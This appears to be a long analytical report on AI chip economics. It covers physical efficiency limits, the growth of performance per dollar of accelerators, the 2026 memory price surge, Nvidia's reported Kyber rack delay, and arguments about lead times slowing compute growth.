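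The forecast date depends more on the assumed growth rate than on the uncertainty about the limit. If efficiency grows 40% a year, a limit five times higher than Ho and colleagues estimate would be reached about five years later. Keeping their estimate but lowering the growth rate from 40% to 12% delays the date by almost three decades. Chips would also be far less efficient in 2031 at the slower rate.

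### Veedrac's prediction and review

In late 2021 the pseudonymous blogger Veedrac argued that chips had far more room to improve than the industry's more pessimistic statements implied. Transistor density had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century, despite many announcements that Moore's law was over. The industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) still projected about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, some 20 times the density of Nvidia's GPUs at the time. Stacking transistors in layers could add much more. Veedrac expected progress to roughly follow the roadmap until 2028, but didn't rule out a sudden stop.

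Density has fallen well short of the roadmap. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 100 million per square millimetre. TSMC's claimed density gains from 5 nm to A14 multiply to about 2.3 (roughly 1.65 × 1.15 × 1.2). With those gains, a GPU made on A14 in 2028 would have about 230 million transistors per square millimetre, less than a quarter of the roadmap's figure. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because a whole GPU is never as dense as its densest circuits, but that explains only part of the gap.

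In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac reviews the argument and finds a "stark lack of progress" in the density of leading chips, attributing much of it to SRAM, the on-chip memory that did not shrink in TSMC's 3 nm N3E process. Veedrac concedes that the original essay "should have clocked how critical the SRAM wall was going to be". TSMC and Intel both claim denser SRAM for their newest nodes, but the improvement is a little under 20% after a long gap.

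The IRDS roadmap has also slipped. It originally forecast that half the spacing between wires would reach 8 nm in 2028 but now gives 2033, so the date has moved back five years in about four years. The IRDS attributes the slower shrinking partly to advanced packaging and to changes such as moving the power supply to the back of the chip, which save space without finer wires. Veedrac leaves open whether manufacturers have hit a plateau or have kept finding easier improvements. If easier improvements displaced the shrinking, manufacturers could still make wires finer later, though probably at a higher cost.

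Other parts of the argument did better, or at least didn't fail. Accelerators improved so much that Veedrac couldn't tell how much transistor density had contributed. The density of DRAM, the main memory of most computers, continued to double about once a decade, faster than Veedrac had expected. But several new kinds of memory that had looked promising in 2021 failed, and Veedrac admits giving too little weight to how rarely such technologies succeed.

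The review also grades an energy-efficiency forecast by a commenter, Jacob Cannell, who gave a 65% chance that GPUs and similar chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. He expected only about a doubling to come from better transistors and the rest from low-precision matrix units. Veedrac was more pessimistic. The review reports a gain of about 2.9-fold so far at 16-bit floating point and 8-bit integers, on course for roughly eightfold by 2028. An AI model produced that estimate, and Veedrac treats it with some irony. The shift to smaller number formats also makes the forecast hard to settle, because a tenfold gain at 4 bits is not equivalent to a tenfold gain at 16.

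Veedrac was right that physics leaves a great deal of room, but the room said little about the next four years. Figures that Ho and colleagues use show how large the difference can be. The spacing between transistor gates is about 48 nm at the 3 nm node, and they take 2.5 nm as the smallest that might be physically possible. If spacing shrank equally in both directions, density could increase by a factor of about 370:

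(48 ÷ 2.5)² ≈ 370

The 2022 edition of the roadmap projected that the spacing would reach only 38 nm by 2037, which by the same calculation gives a factor of 1.6. Manufacturers would use up the 370-fold gain in 17 years at classic Moore's law's rate of 41% a year, but in nearly 90 years at the 7% a year implied by TSMC's plans.

### From an energy limit to a training budget

A limit on energy efficiency eventually limits cost too, because developers have to pay for electricity even if chips become almost free. Ho and colleagues calculate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At today's efficiency, free chips would make computing 11 times cheaper. Multiplying that by the 207-fold gain in efficiency gives a maximum cost reduction of about 2,300-fold, unless electricity also becomes cheaper or developers use smaller number formats.

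Economic models can produce much higher ceilings from the same estimate. *GATE* uses the 4-bit limit to set a maximum of 10²³ operations per year for each dollar spent on hardware, 100,000 times its starting value of 10¹⁸. This assumes that a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules, the equivalent of electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. With electricity at 10 cents and the 16-bit arithmetic used for the starting value, the ceiling would be about 10²¹, 1,000 times the starting value. *GATE* acknowledges that other bottlenecks could intervene before chips reach the energy limit. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast allowed for a roughly millionfold gain.

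Physical limits matter for a forecast that runs to 2050, because they cap how far an exponential trend can continue, but they have almost no effect on a forecast for 2030. Electricity is only about a tenth of an H100's lifetime cost, so a chip that was 40% more energy-efficient but otherwise the same would lower the total by less than 3%. Most of the remaining cost is the price of the chip, which physical limits do not determine.

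## How much computing a dollar of AI chips buys

An accelerator's price depends on both the market and manufacturing cost, so a forecast of training cost needs to use price-performance rather than transistor density. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use nearly the same transistors as the H100, but in late 2025 Blackwell's GB300 provided 2.3 times as much peak computing per dollar as the H100.

### Twelve quarters of chip purchases

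That figure comes from a 2026 study for Epoch AI by Venkat Somala, which covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, he divided the performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Performance here means peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. Both come to about 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second, because halving the bits in each number roughly doubles the speed. This measure therefore excludes most of the improvement from smaller number formats.

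Dividing one total by the other also weights each chip by spending. These are the figures for the last quarter of 2025:

| Chip | Spending ($ billion) | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 15.5 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | 32.0 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.3 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 1.6 | 5.88 |
| Others | 9.0 | 2.42 |

The spending-weighted average is 2.3. The plain average of the six rows is higher, at 3.0, because Trainium2 and the TPU v6e have the highest values but account for only 5% of spending.

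Fitting a constant growth rate to the 12 quarters shows performance per dollar rising 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. Actual growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and H200. It rose to close to 100% a year after Blackwell chips took over.

Growth was so uneven that a trend fitted to a short period depends heavily on where the period starts and ends. Over five years, a dollar's worth of chips would become 1.3 times as powerful at the rate before mid-2024, 32 times at the rate after it, and about 7 times at the 49% rate fitted to the full period. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower full-period rate of 40% a year, with performance per dollar rising from 0.92 to 2.32. The fitted rate is higher because the values stay low for six quarters, climb, and then level off,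 with growth of less than 3% in the final quarter.

The fitted growth rate would also fall only slowly if improvement stopped. If performance per dollar had not improved at all in 2026, adding four quarters at the same level would still give 41% a year. Epoch AI's trends page, updated in November 2026, still lists 49%, but the sales data behind that figure end in 2025. The 90% interval is probably too narrow, because it comes from resampling 12 quarters that include only one change of chip generation.

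Some of the rise did not come from better chips. The H100 offered 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, after adjusting for inflation, because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules, offered a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. It made up 11% of spending in the first quarter of 2025 and almost none by the third. Average performance per dollar rose 42% between those two quarters, but only 30% with the H20 left out.

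### Nine years from the P100 to the GB300

A longer comparison depends less on a single change of generation. After inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, and it is about 200 times as fast by the same measure. Per dollar, that makes it about 37 times as good:

37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49, or 49% a year

The exact match with the three-year fit is partly luck, since the result depends on which two chips are compared. The P100 also predates matrix instructions, which gave a one-time gain. But the comparison covers nine years and several chip generations, so the 49% is unlikely to come only from the switch to Blackwell.

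Price-performance can rise this fast without better transistors partly because logic dies are a small part of an AI chip's cost. Epoch AI estimates that they made up about 13% of component costs in late 2025. Nvidia could put two dies in each Blackwell GPU and more than double its speed without doubling its price. But each extra die also needs more memory, which has become the most expensive component.

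### The effect of profit margins

Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 (5.88 ÷ 2.33). Much of this gap comes from Epoch AI using different kinds of prices for the two companies. Google designs its own chips, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for them. For Nvidia's chips, it counts the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit.

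Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in its most recent quarter, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS's *Nvidia varnar*, so production costs were about a quarter of revenue. If the same margin applied to the GB300, its performance per dollar of production cost would be:

2.33 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 9.3

That is well above the TPU's 5.88. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia's margin covers all its products and Google's cost includes its partners' profit, but margins could account for the whole gap. Google gets TPUs at that low cost when it trains its own models, but a developer who rents one also pays Google's cloud margin.

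Average price-performance can therefore change when buyers switch suppliers. Moving a tenth of all spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e would raise the average by 15% without any technical progress. Such a shift may be under way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, Google's main partner for TPUs, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to outside customers, at prices that will include more profit.

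### Why earlier estimates were lower

Researchers have measured price-performance since long before the current boom, and most of them found slower growth.

| Estimate | Chips and measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace (2017) | GPUs and ordinary processors | 3.6 years | 21% |
| Bergal (2019) | GPUs, 32-bit | 4.4 years | 17% |
| Bergal (2019) | GPUs, 16-bit | 3.0 years | 26% |
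| Bergal (2019) | GPUs, 16-bit fused multiply-add | 1.8 years | 47% |
| Epoch AI (2022) | All GPUs, 32-bit | 2.46 years | 33% |
| Epoch AI (2022) | GPUs used in machine learning, 32-bit | 2.07 years | 40% |
| Epoch AI (2022) | Top GPUs, 32-bit | 2.95 years | 26% |
| Epoch AI (2026) | AI chips, weighted by spending | 1.7 years | 49% |

Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that the price of computing was falling tenfold about every 12 years, after decades of falling tenfold about every four. She called this finding tentative. Her sources had conflicting figures for prices and speeds, and errors that make little difference to a trend over several decades can obscure a few years of progress.

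The number format explains much of the spread. Bergal's three estimates, also for AI Impacts, range from 17% to 47% a year depending on which operations she counted. The fastest is for fused multiply-add, which multiplies and adds in one step and is the main operation in a neural network. But Epoch AI's 2022 report argues that this estimate's nine data points are too few. Its own analysis of 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 found little difference between 16-bit and 32-bit trends.

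For chips as recent as Rubin, 32-bit speed leaves out much of what AI developers gain. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses this measure and warns that real performance in AI training may therefore be higher.

The choice of chips also affects the measured trend. The 2022 data counted every GPU model once, regardless of sales, and many were made for video games. GPUs used in machine learning improved faster, but the report suggests this may only reflect laboratories starting to buy better ones. Its preferred estimate of the underlying doubling time was 2.5 years. The 2026 study has a similar weakness, since its average rises whenever spending moves to better chips already on sale.

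The estimates measure different things, so they don't show that progress sped up from 17% to 49% a year. The 2026 figure is the closest to what AI developers bought. The choice of estimate matters for a long forecast because, over ten years, the computing a dollar buys grows 17-fold at 33% a year and 54-fold at 49%.

### Memory prices in 2026

All of these figures predate the sharp rise in memory prices in 2026. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an accelerator, had already grown from 52% to 63% of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* puts spending on components at $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, with HBM accounting for about two-thirds of the increase. At HBM's late-2025 share, a 10% rise in its price adds over 6% to component costs, while the same rise in wafer prices adds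 little more than 1%.

Accelerator makers can't relieve the shortage by outbidding other users of HBM, because AI chips by Epoch AI's estimate already took over 90% of the supply in 2025. More HBM has to come from new factories or from capacity that now makes ordinary DRAM, which has become scarce as well. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* relays estimates from TrendForce that contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, with a further 20% to come in the fourth. Together these would triple the price in nine months:

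1.8 × 1.4 × 1.2 ≈ 3.0

TrendForce's fourth-quarter forecast for conventional DRAM is lower, at 10 to 15%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest version of HBM, to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, an accelerator with 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) would contain $6,900 to $12,700 of memory. Each die would add only about $1,500 of silicon, even at the estimated price of an A14 wafer.

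Cloud companies are already paying more for components. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) notes that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion, or 13%, of its planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices. Meta raised its capital spending range by $10 billion, citing the same cause.

The most dramatic forecast is in TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), which expects memory's share of the large cloud companies' capital spending to rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while the total grows by half. If so, spending on everything else would fall by about 9%:

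1.5 × 0.32 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 0.91

TrendForce published that forecast in August, before price growth slowed.

### What buyers and renters pay

Nvidia has passed some of the increase on to customers. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that Nvidia told customers in August 2026 that systems shipped from early 2027, including those with Blackwell and Rubin chips, would cost over 15% more. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the rise to memory prices. A 15% price increase lowers performance per dollar by 13%, which is about four months of progress at 49% annual growth.

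Memory costs may not explain the whole price increase. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 75% to 71 or 72%. If a system that cost $25 to make and sold for $100 now sells for $115 at a margin of 71.5%, its production cost has risen to about $33. The price would have risen by $15 and the cost by $8, so Nvidia would earn more on each system despite the lower percentage margin. This is only a rough guide because the margin covers all of Nvidia's products, but it suggests that Nvidia is also charging for scarcity.

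Many developers rent accelerators by the hour, and rents respond to the market faster than purchase prices do. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the average H100 rent falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. The average was still $2.80 in March 2026, even though chips for immediate hire had sold out by then. An average of posted prices can miss a shortage when no chips are available at those prices. The typical range for contracts rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, about 40% at the midpoint.

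Later data show larger increases for newer chips. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, using figures from Ornn Data, reported in October that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The H200 has the same computing silicon as the H100 but more and faster memory, so its steeper rise may reflect demand for memory. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and was arguing that GPUs hold their value well, but other sources also show prices rising. IntuitionLabs, a technology company, found that Amazon had raised its rate for reserved blocks of H100s by 15% between August and October, and that the cloud provider Runpod had raised its H100 price by 21%.

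The sources agree less on the level of rental prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in recorded transactions and $3.53 in advertisements. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for the B200 in late November, but this is an "implied" price and far above other measures. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median advertised rent for the newest group of GPUs at $5.45 in November, up from $2.12 two years earlier, though part of that increase may come from more expensive models joining the list.

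How much of the 2023 to 2025 gains a developer kept in 2026 therefore depends on whether it buys or rents its chips. A buyer who pays 15% more has lost a few months of progress. If the B200 figure is right, a dollar of rent buys less than half as much computing as in January (1 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 0.45), which cancels about two years of progress at the 49% rate.

### Scarcity and technical slowdown

Old chips help separate the effect of slower chip progress from that of rising demand, because an H100 is as fast now as when Nvidia launched it in 2022. If progress in new chips had only slowed, the H100 would lose value more slowly, but its rent would not rise. A rise in rent has to come from demand growing faster than supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes such a surge in demand, noting that Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripled in one quarter. In Sarı's data, GPUs from before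 2020 have kept getting cheaper, so newer chips are still making the oldest ones obsolete.

Memory makers are also rationing supply. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that price growth has slowed even though industry sources expect the leading manufacturers to cut DRAM supply by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. Prices no longer reflect the full shortage, partly because long-term contracts limit them. Such limits cover nearly half of purchases, according to *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* on the Russian site MegaObzor.

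A shortage can also make accelerators worse without raising their price. IT之家 relays a report that Nvidia may cut the memory stacks of its planned Rubin Ultra from 12 layers to 8. Each GPU would have a third less memory, and the same supply of memory chips would be enough for 50% more GPUs. Peak speed per dollar would not fall, even though many programs would run more slowly.

Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. TrendForce's quarterly estimates for 2027 add up to a further 8 to 31% rise in DRAM prices over the year. If the lower figures are right, almost all of that rise will come in the first half. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilize around the middle of the year. Sims reports that experts expect tight supply until at least 2028 and that the memory maker SK Hynix expects DRAM shortages to continue into the next decade.

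Even after supply recovers, slow gains in DRAM density may limit price-performance. Density doubles only about once a decade, or 7% a year, and memory now makes up most of an accelerator's component cost. Cheaper computing will then have to come from less memory per operation, cheaper manufacturing or lower profit margins.

Rubin will be the next test of the 49% trend. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026, so Rubin purchases will mostly count from late 2026 onwards. For the trend to hold in mid-2027, a dollar has to buy about 4.2 times as much computing as it did with an H100 in 2025 (2.33 × 1.49^1.5). Rubin's 16-bit speed is only four times the H100's, so for 16-bit work it would have to cost less than $25,000, which is below the H100's 2025 price and hard to imagine at current memory prices. Counted in 4-bit operations, Rubin performs 8.8 times as many bit-operations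 per second as the H100 and could cost up to $54,000 without falling below the trend. Developers who can train in 4 bits may therefore stay on the trend, while those who still need 16 bits will probably fall behind it.

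## Nvidia's yearly releases and the reported delay of its Kyber rack

Nvidia now sells its newest accelerators in racks, cabinets in which dozens of chips share power, cooling and fast connections. A rack can be late even when its chips are on time, because it also depends on circuit boards, switches and cables. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's next rack, Kyber, had been delayed from 2027 to 2028 because its central circuit board was too hard to make.

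### A new product every year

Nvidia aims to release a new data-centre product each year. Blackwell came out in 2024 and the B300 in 2025, and Nvidia began shipping Rubin in early August 2026, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 and Feynman, the next generation, in 2028.

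TSMC takes about three years between major nodes, so Nvidia can't move to a new one with each yearly release. Nvidia stayed on the 5 nm class from the H100 to the B300 and moved to 3 nm only with Rubin, more than three years after TSMC began producing 3 nm chips in volume. So a delay of a few months at TSMC wouldn't necessarily delay Nvidia's products.

Between changes of node, Nvidia improves its products through packaging, number formats, memory and connections. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, as 160 gigabytes per second for the P100 of 2016, 900 for the H100 and 3,000 for Rubin:

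(3,000 ÷ 160)^(1/10) ≈ 1.34, or 34% a year

By comparison, the 16-bit speed of each die grew only about 8% a year between the H100 and the B300.

A company can also keep to its release schedule by accepting a smaller gain. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Nvidia lowered Rubin's published memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second and its NVLink speed from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second. Nvidia gave no reason, but Hardwareluxx says the main problem with NVLink was reportedly keeping the electrical signals clean at the planned frequency. Rubin's headline computing speed stayed the same, so price-performance figures based on peak speed would not reflect the change. A program limited by memory bandwidth would run up to 13% slower than the earlier figures implied. Rubin's memory bandwidth still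 exceeds the original 2025 target of 13 terabytes per second, which Nvidia had raised repeatedly before this cut.

### SemiAnalysis's report on Kyber

Nvidia's current rack design, Oberon, links 72 GPU packages with copper cables. Kyber would link 144 packages in one cabinet. Doing this with cables would take more than 20,000 of them, so Nvidia designed a rigid circuit board, the midplane, to carry signals between the GPUs and the switches that connect them. The midplane consists of three 26-layer sections bonded into a single board of nearly a square metre, according to trade analyses cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026).

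A board with many layers is hard to produce because a defect in one inner layer can ruin the whole board. If each layer had a 99% chance of having no such defect, a 20-layer board, typical of a high-end server, would have a yield of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 78 layers, the yield would be 0.99⁷⁸, or about 46%. A later article, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, reports that Kyber's board has 156 layers, twice as many, which would lower the yield to about 21%.

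SemiAnalysis estimated Kyber's delay at more than 12 months. It also reported that Nvidia had cancelled its fallback, a design called NVL72x2 that would have joined two Oberon racks back to back. Cloud companies had objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. Another planned system, NVL576, would connect eight racks with optical links, but SemiAnalysis expected it to be delayed too or to ship only in small numbers.

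Tom's Hardware also reports that about a week earlier, Nvidia had dropped the version of Rubin Ultra with four computing dies per package because of manufacturing concerns, leaving only a two-die version. The table combines the two reported changes.

| Rack | Year | GPU packages | Dies per package | Linked dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell in Oberon | 2025 | 72 | 2 | 144 |
| Rubin in Oberon | 2026 | 72 | 2 | 144 |
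| Rubin Ultra in Kyber, original plan | 2027 | 144 | 4 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra in Oberon, after the reported changes | 2027 | 72 | 2 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber, after the reported changes | 2028 | 144 | 2 | 288 |

Nvidia originally planned to quadruple the number of closely linked dies in 2027. If the reports are right, the number won't grow that year and will only double in 2028. The changes came from problems with a circuit board and with assembling a large package, not from a late process node. Such boards and packages are two of the techniques meant to make up for slower progress in transistors.

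### Nvidia's response

Nvidia responded to the report by saying "Our roadmap is intact", but didn't tell Tom's Hardware whether that meant the original dates or a revised plan. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) treats the statement as a denial and cites Taiwanese suppliers who thought a delay was unlikely to alter the chip roadmap. In mid-July, Jensen Huang promised large volumes of the current product but did not address the Kyber reports, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026).

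When Nvidia reported results in November, Colette Kress, the finance chief and interim chief executive since Huang's resignation that month, said that "our roadmap is on track". This could be true even if SemiAnalysis's account is correct, because Nvidia could release Rubin Ultra in 2027 in the older Oberon rack and still meet its chip schedule.

The many articles about the delay add little evidence, since they all rely on SemiAnalysis. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* reports that shares in Asian suppliers fell by 10 to 18%, but an investor it cites attributed the fall mostly to profit-taking after very large gains. SemiAnalysis later described a 72-GPU Rubin rack that SpaceX is developing with an 84-layer midplane, so a second company has chosen the same approach, but with a simpler board. Nvidia has not confirmed the delay, but it is more likely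 than not, because the technical account is specific and Nvidia has not rebutted it.

Rubin itself shows no sign of delay. It brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. According to Kerravala, the largest cloud companies put it into operation in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell systems took.

### Why the number of linked chips matters

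A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one GPU. A hypothetical model with 10 trillion weights would occupy 5.6 terabytes at 4.5 bits per weight, while a Rubin GPU has 0.288 terabytes of memory. The developer would have to divide the model among at least 20 GPUs, which would exchange intermediate results at every layer. NVLink is fast enough for this within a rack, but the connections between racks are much slower. Supermicro, which builds Rubin racks, says the 72 GPUs in each rack operate as one machine, and it connects 16 racks over a separate network to form a unit of 1,152 GPUs.

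The size of the linked group matters most for running a model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPUs have to read the weights from memory. With 72 GPUs at 19.2 terabytes per second each, this takes:

5.6 ÷ (72 × 19.2) ≈ 0.004 seconds

With 144 GPUs, each token takes half as long, so a user could receive an answer up to twice as fast. Two separate racks can serve more users than one, but each user still waits 0.004 seconds per token, and each rack must store its own copy of the weights. A linked group of 144 GPUs stores only one copy, which leaves more memory for users' conversations. This calculation ignores communication time and assumes the model uses all its weights for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of them, which makes each token faster on either rack.

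Training depends less on the size of the group, because a large run uses tens of thousands of GPUs and must connect many racks in any case. Typically, several groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model and work through different data. They compare their proposed changes to the weights only once per step, so a slower network is often good enough. A larger group helps when the model is too big to divide efficiently among 72 GPUs. If the extra communication lowered a run's speed from 40% of peak to 36%, the developer would need 11% more chips or time for the same training compute. That is less than four months of progress at the 49% yearly growth in price-performance that Epoch AI measured.

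Developers also have other suppliers, as they did when Intel fell behind. The Decoder says AMD's MI500X and a version of Google's eighth-generation TPU could benefit from a Kyber delay. According to Hardwareluxx, AMD's Helios rack already has higher published memory bandwidth per GPU than Rubin, at 23.3 terabytes per second against 19.2, though neither figure comes from running actual programs.

### Shortages of 3 nm wafers and memory

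The Kyber delay affects how closely Nvidia can link its dies, but the number it can sell depends on wafers and memory, which are both scarce. Several families of accelerators, including Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3, moved to TSMC's 3 nm node in 2026, so chips once made on different processes now compete for the same production lines. Industry estimates put the node's use above 100% of capacity. A factory can exceed its stated capacity for a while because that figure allows for maintenance and changes of product, but there is no room for growth without new equipment.

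HBM puts similar pressure on memory factories. Micron, a memory maker, has said that HBM needs about three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. If the number of wafers is fixed, each extra gigabyte of HBM for accelerators leaves about three fewer gigabytes of memory for phones, PCs and servers. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts.

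The world's computing capacity is the number of chips multiplied by their average performance, so a shortage can slow its growth just as slower technical progress can.

Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year, which ends in January 2028. If all its prices rose by 15%, as customers have been told to expect for AI systems, it would ship about 52% more hardware (1.75 ÷ 1.15 = 1.52). Shipped computing capacity would therefore grow by about half even if the chips didn't improve. If each chip also became 1.3 times as fast, shipped capacity would roughly double. These estimates are rough because revenue also depends on which products customers choose.

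This split also shows why the smaller Rubin Ultra may reduce total computing capacity less than it appears to. If the supply of 3 nm wafers limits production, Nvidia can make the same number of dies whether it puts two or four in each package. Buyers would need more packages and racks for the same capacity, which would raise the cost of connections and floor space. The Decoder reports that Nvidia plans to make up for Kyber by selling more Oberon racks.

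A shortage can reduce quality. Nvidia had asked memory makers for HBM4 that runs at 11.7 gigabits per second per pin, but reportedly lowered this to 9.6. The lower requirement may let suppliers sell Nvidia parts that would have failed the original one.

Scarcity has the clearest effect on older hardware. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports Kress's remark that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. New factories can reverse this, but slowly. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, largely because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and that building a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years. A shortage that began in 2026 could therefore last until 2028 or beyond even if chip development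 does not slow.

### The lead-time argument

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that delays like these will slow the growth of computing as AI companies become larger, because larger projects have longer lead times. The lead time is the time between planning a new AI model, with the computing it needs, and deploying it. Small projects can rent GPUs almost at once, but larger ones have to wait for whatever takes longest to build.

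| What limits the project | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

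Epoch AI estimates from these figures that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. It assumes that investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once, because they don't know what it will return, and that they will wait for results from each stage of expansion before paying for the next.

The argument then applies this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. Reaching a trillion dollars takes a 67-fold increase, or about 5.3 years at that rate, which gives a date of around 2030. The increase also amounts to 1.8 tenfold steps, so the lead time is 1.8 years longer at the end than at the start. Over the whole period, the extra wait averages half of that, 0.9 years. If each yearly round of investment has to wait that much longer:

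5.3 rounds × 0.9 years ≈ 5 years

The trillion-dollar cluster would then arrive around 2035, the date Epoch AI gives. Average growth over the decade would fall from 2.2-fold to about 1.5-fold a year.

The date is sensitive to the estimated lead times. If a tenfold increase adds only four months, which Epoch AI considers plausible, the same calculation gives a delay of about 1.6 years and a date of 2032. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size typically take one to two years.

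A more basic objection is that long lead times don't slow growth if investors order ahead. A company that plans five years in advance can still open a larger data centre every year. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, doesn't explicitly include waiting, and its optimal plan is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result the 2025 article calls dubious. Nvidia commits only some of its spending years ahead. About $118 billion of its $390 billion in commitments is for fiscal years that begin in 2028 or later, so it is not waiting to see how each generation sells. It has also guaranteed $105 billion in credit for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. Such guarantees let construction start earlier by moving the risk to Nvidia, which could lose heavily if demand fell.

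Even if the argument is right, it applies to a developer's total computing capacity, not to its largest training run. Epoch AI expected that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. That would leave a smaller share for experiments and customers, so it can't go on for long.

### Growth of the largest sites

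Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, which is a 3.3-fold increase each year (2^(12/7)). At first sight this contradicts the lead-time argument, which has computing growing at 2.2-fold a year and slowing. But the record counts computing capacity, while the argument counts dollars. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, the spending on chips needed to keep up with the record grows by:

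3.28 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.2-fold a year

This matches OpenAI's rate before adjusting for lead times. The exact match is partly luck, but there is no sign of a slowdown in the largest sites so far.

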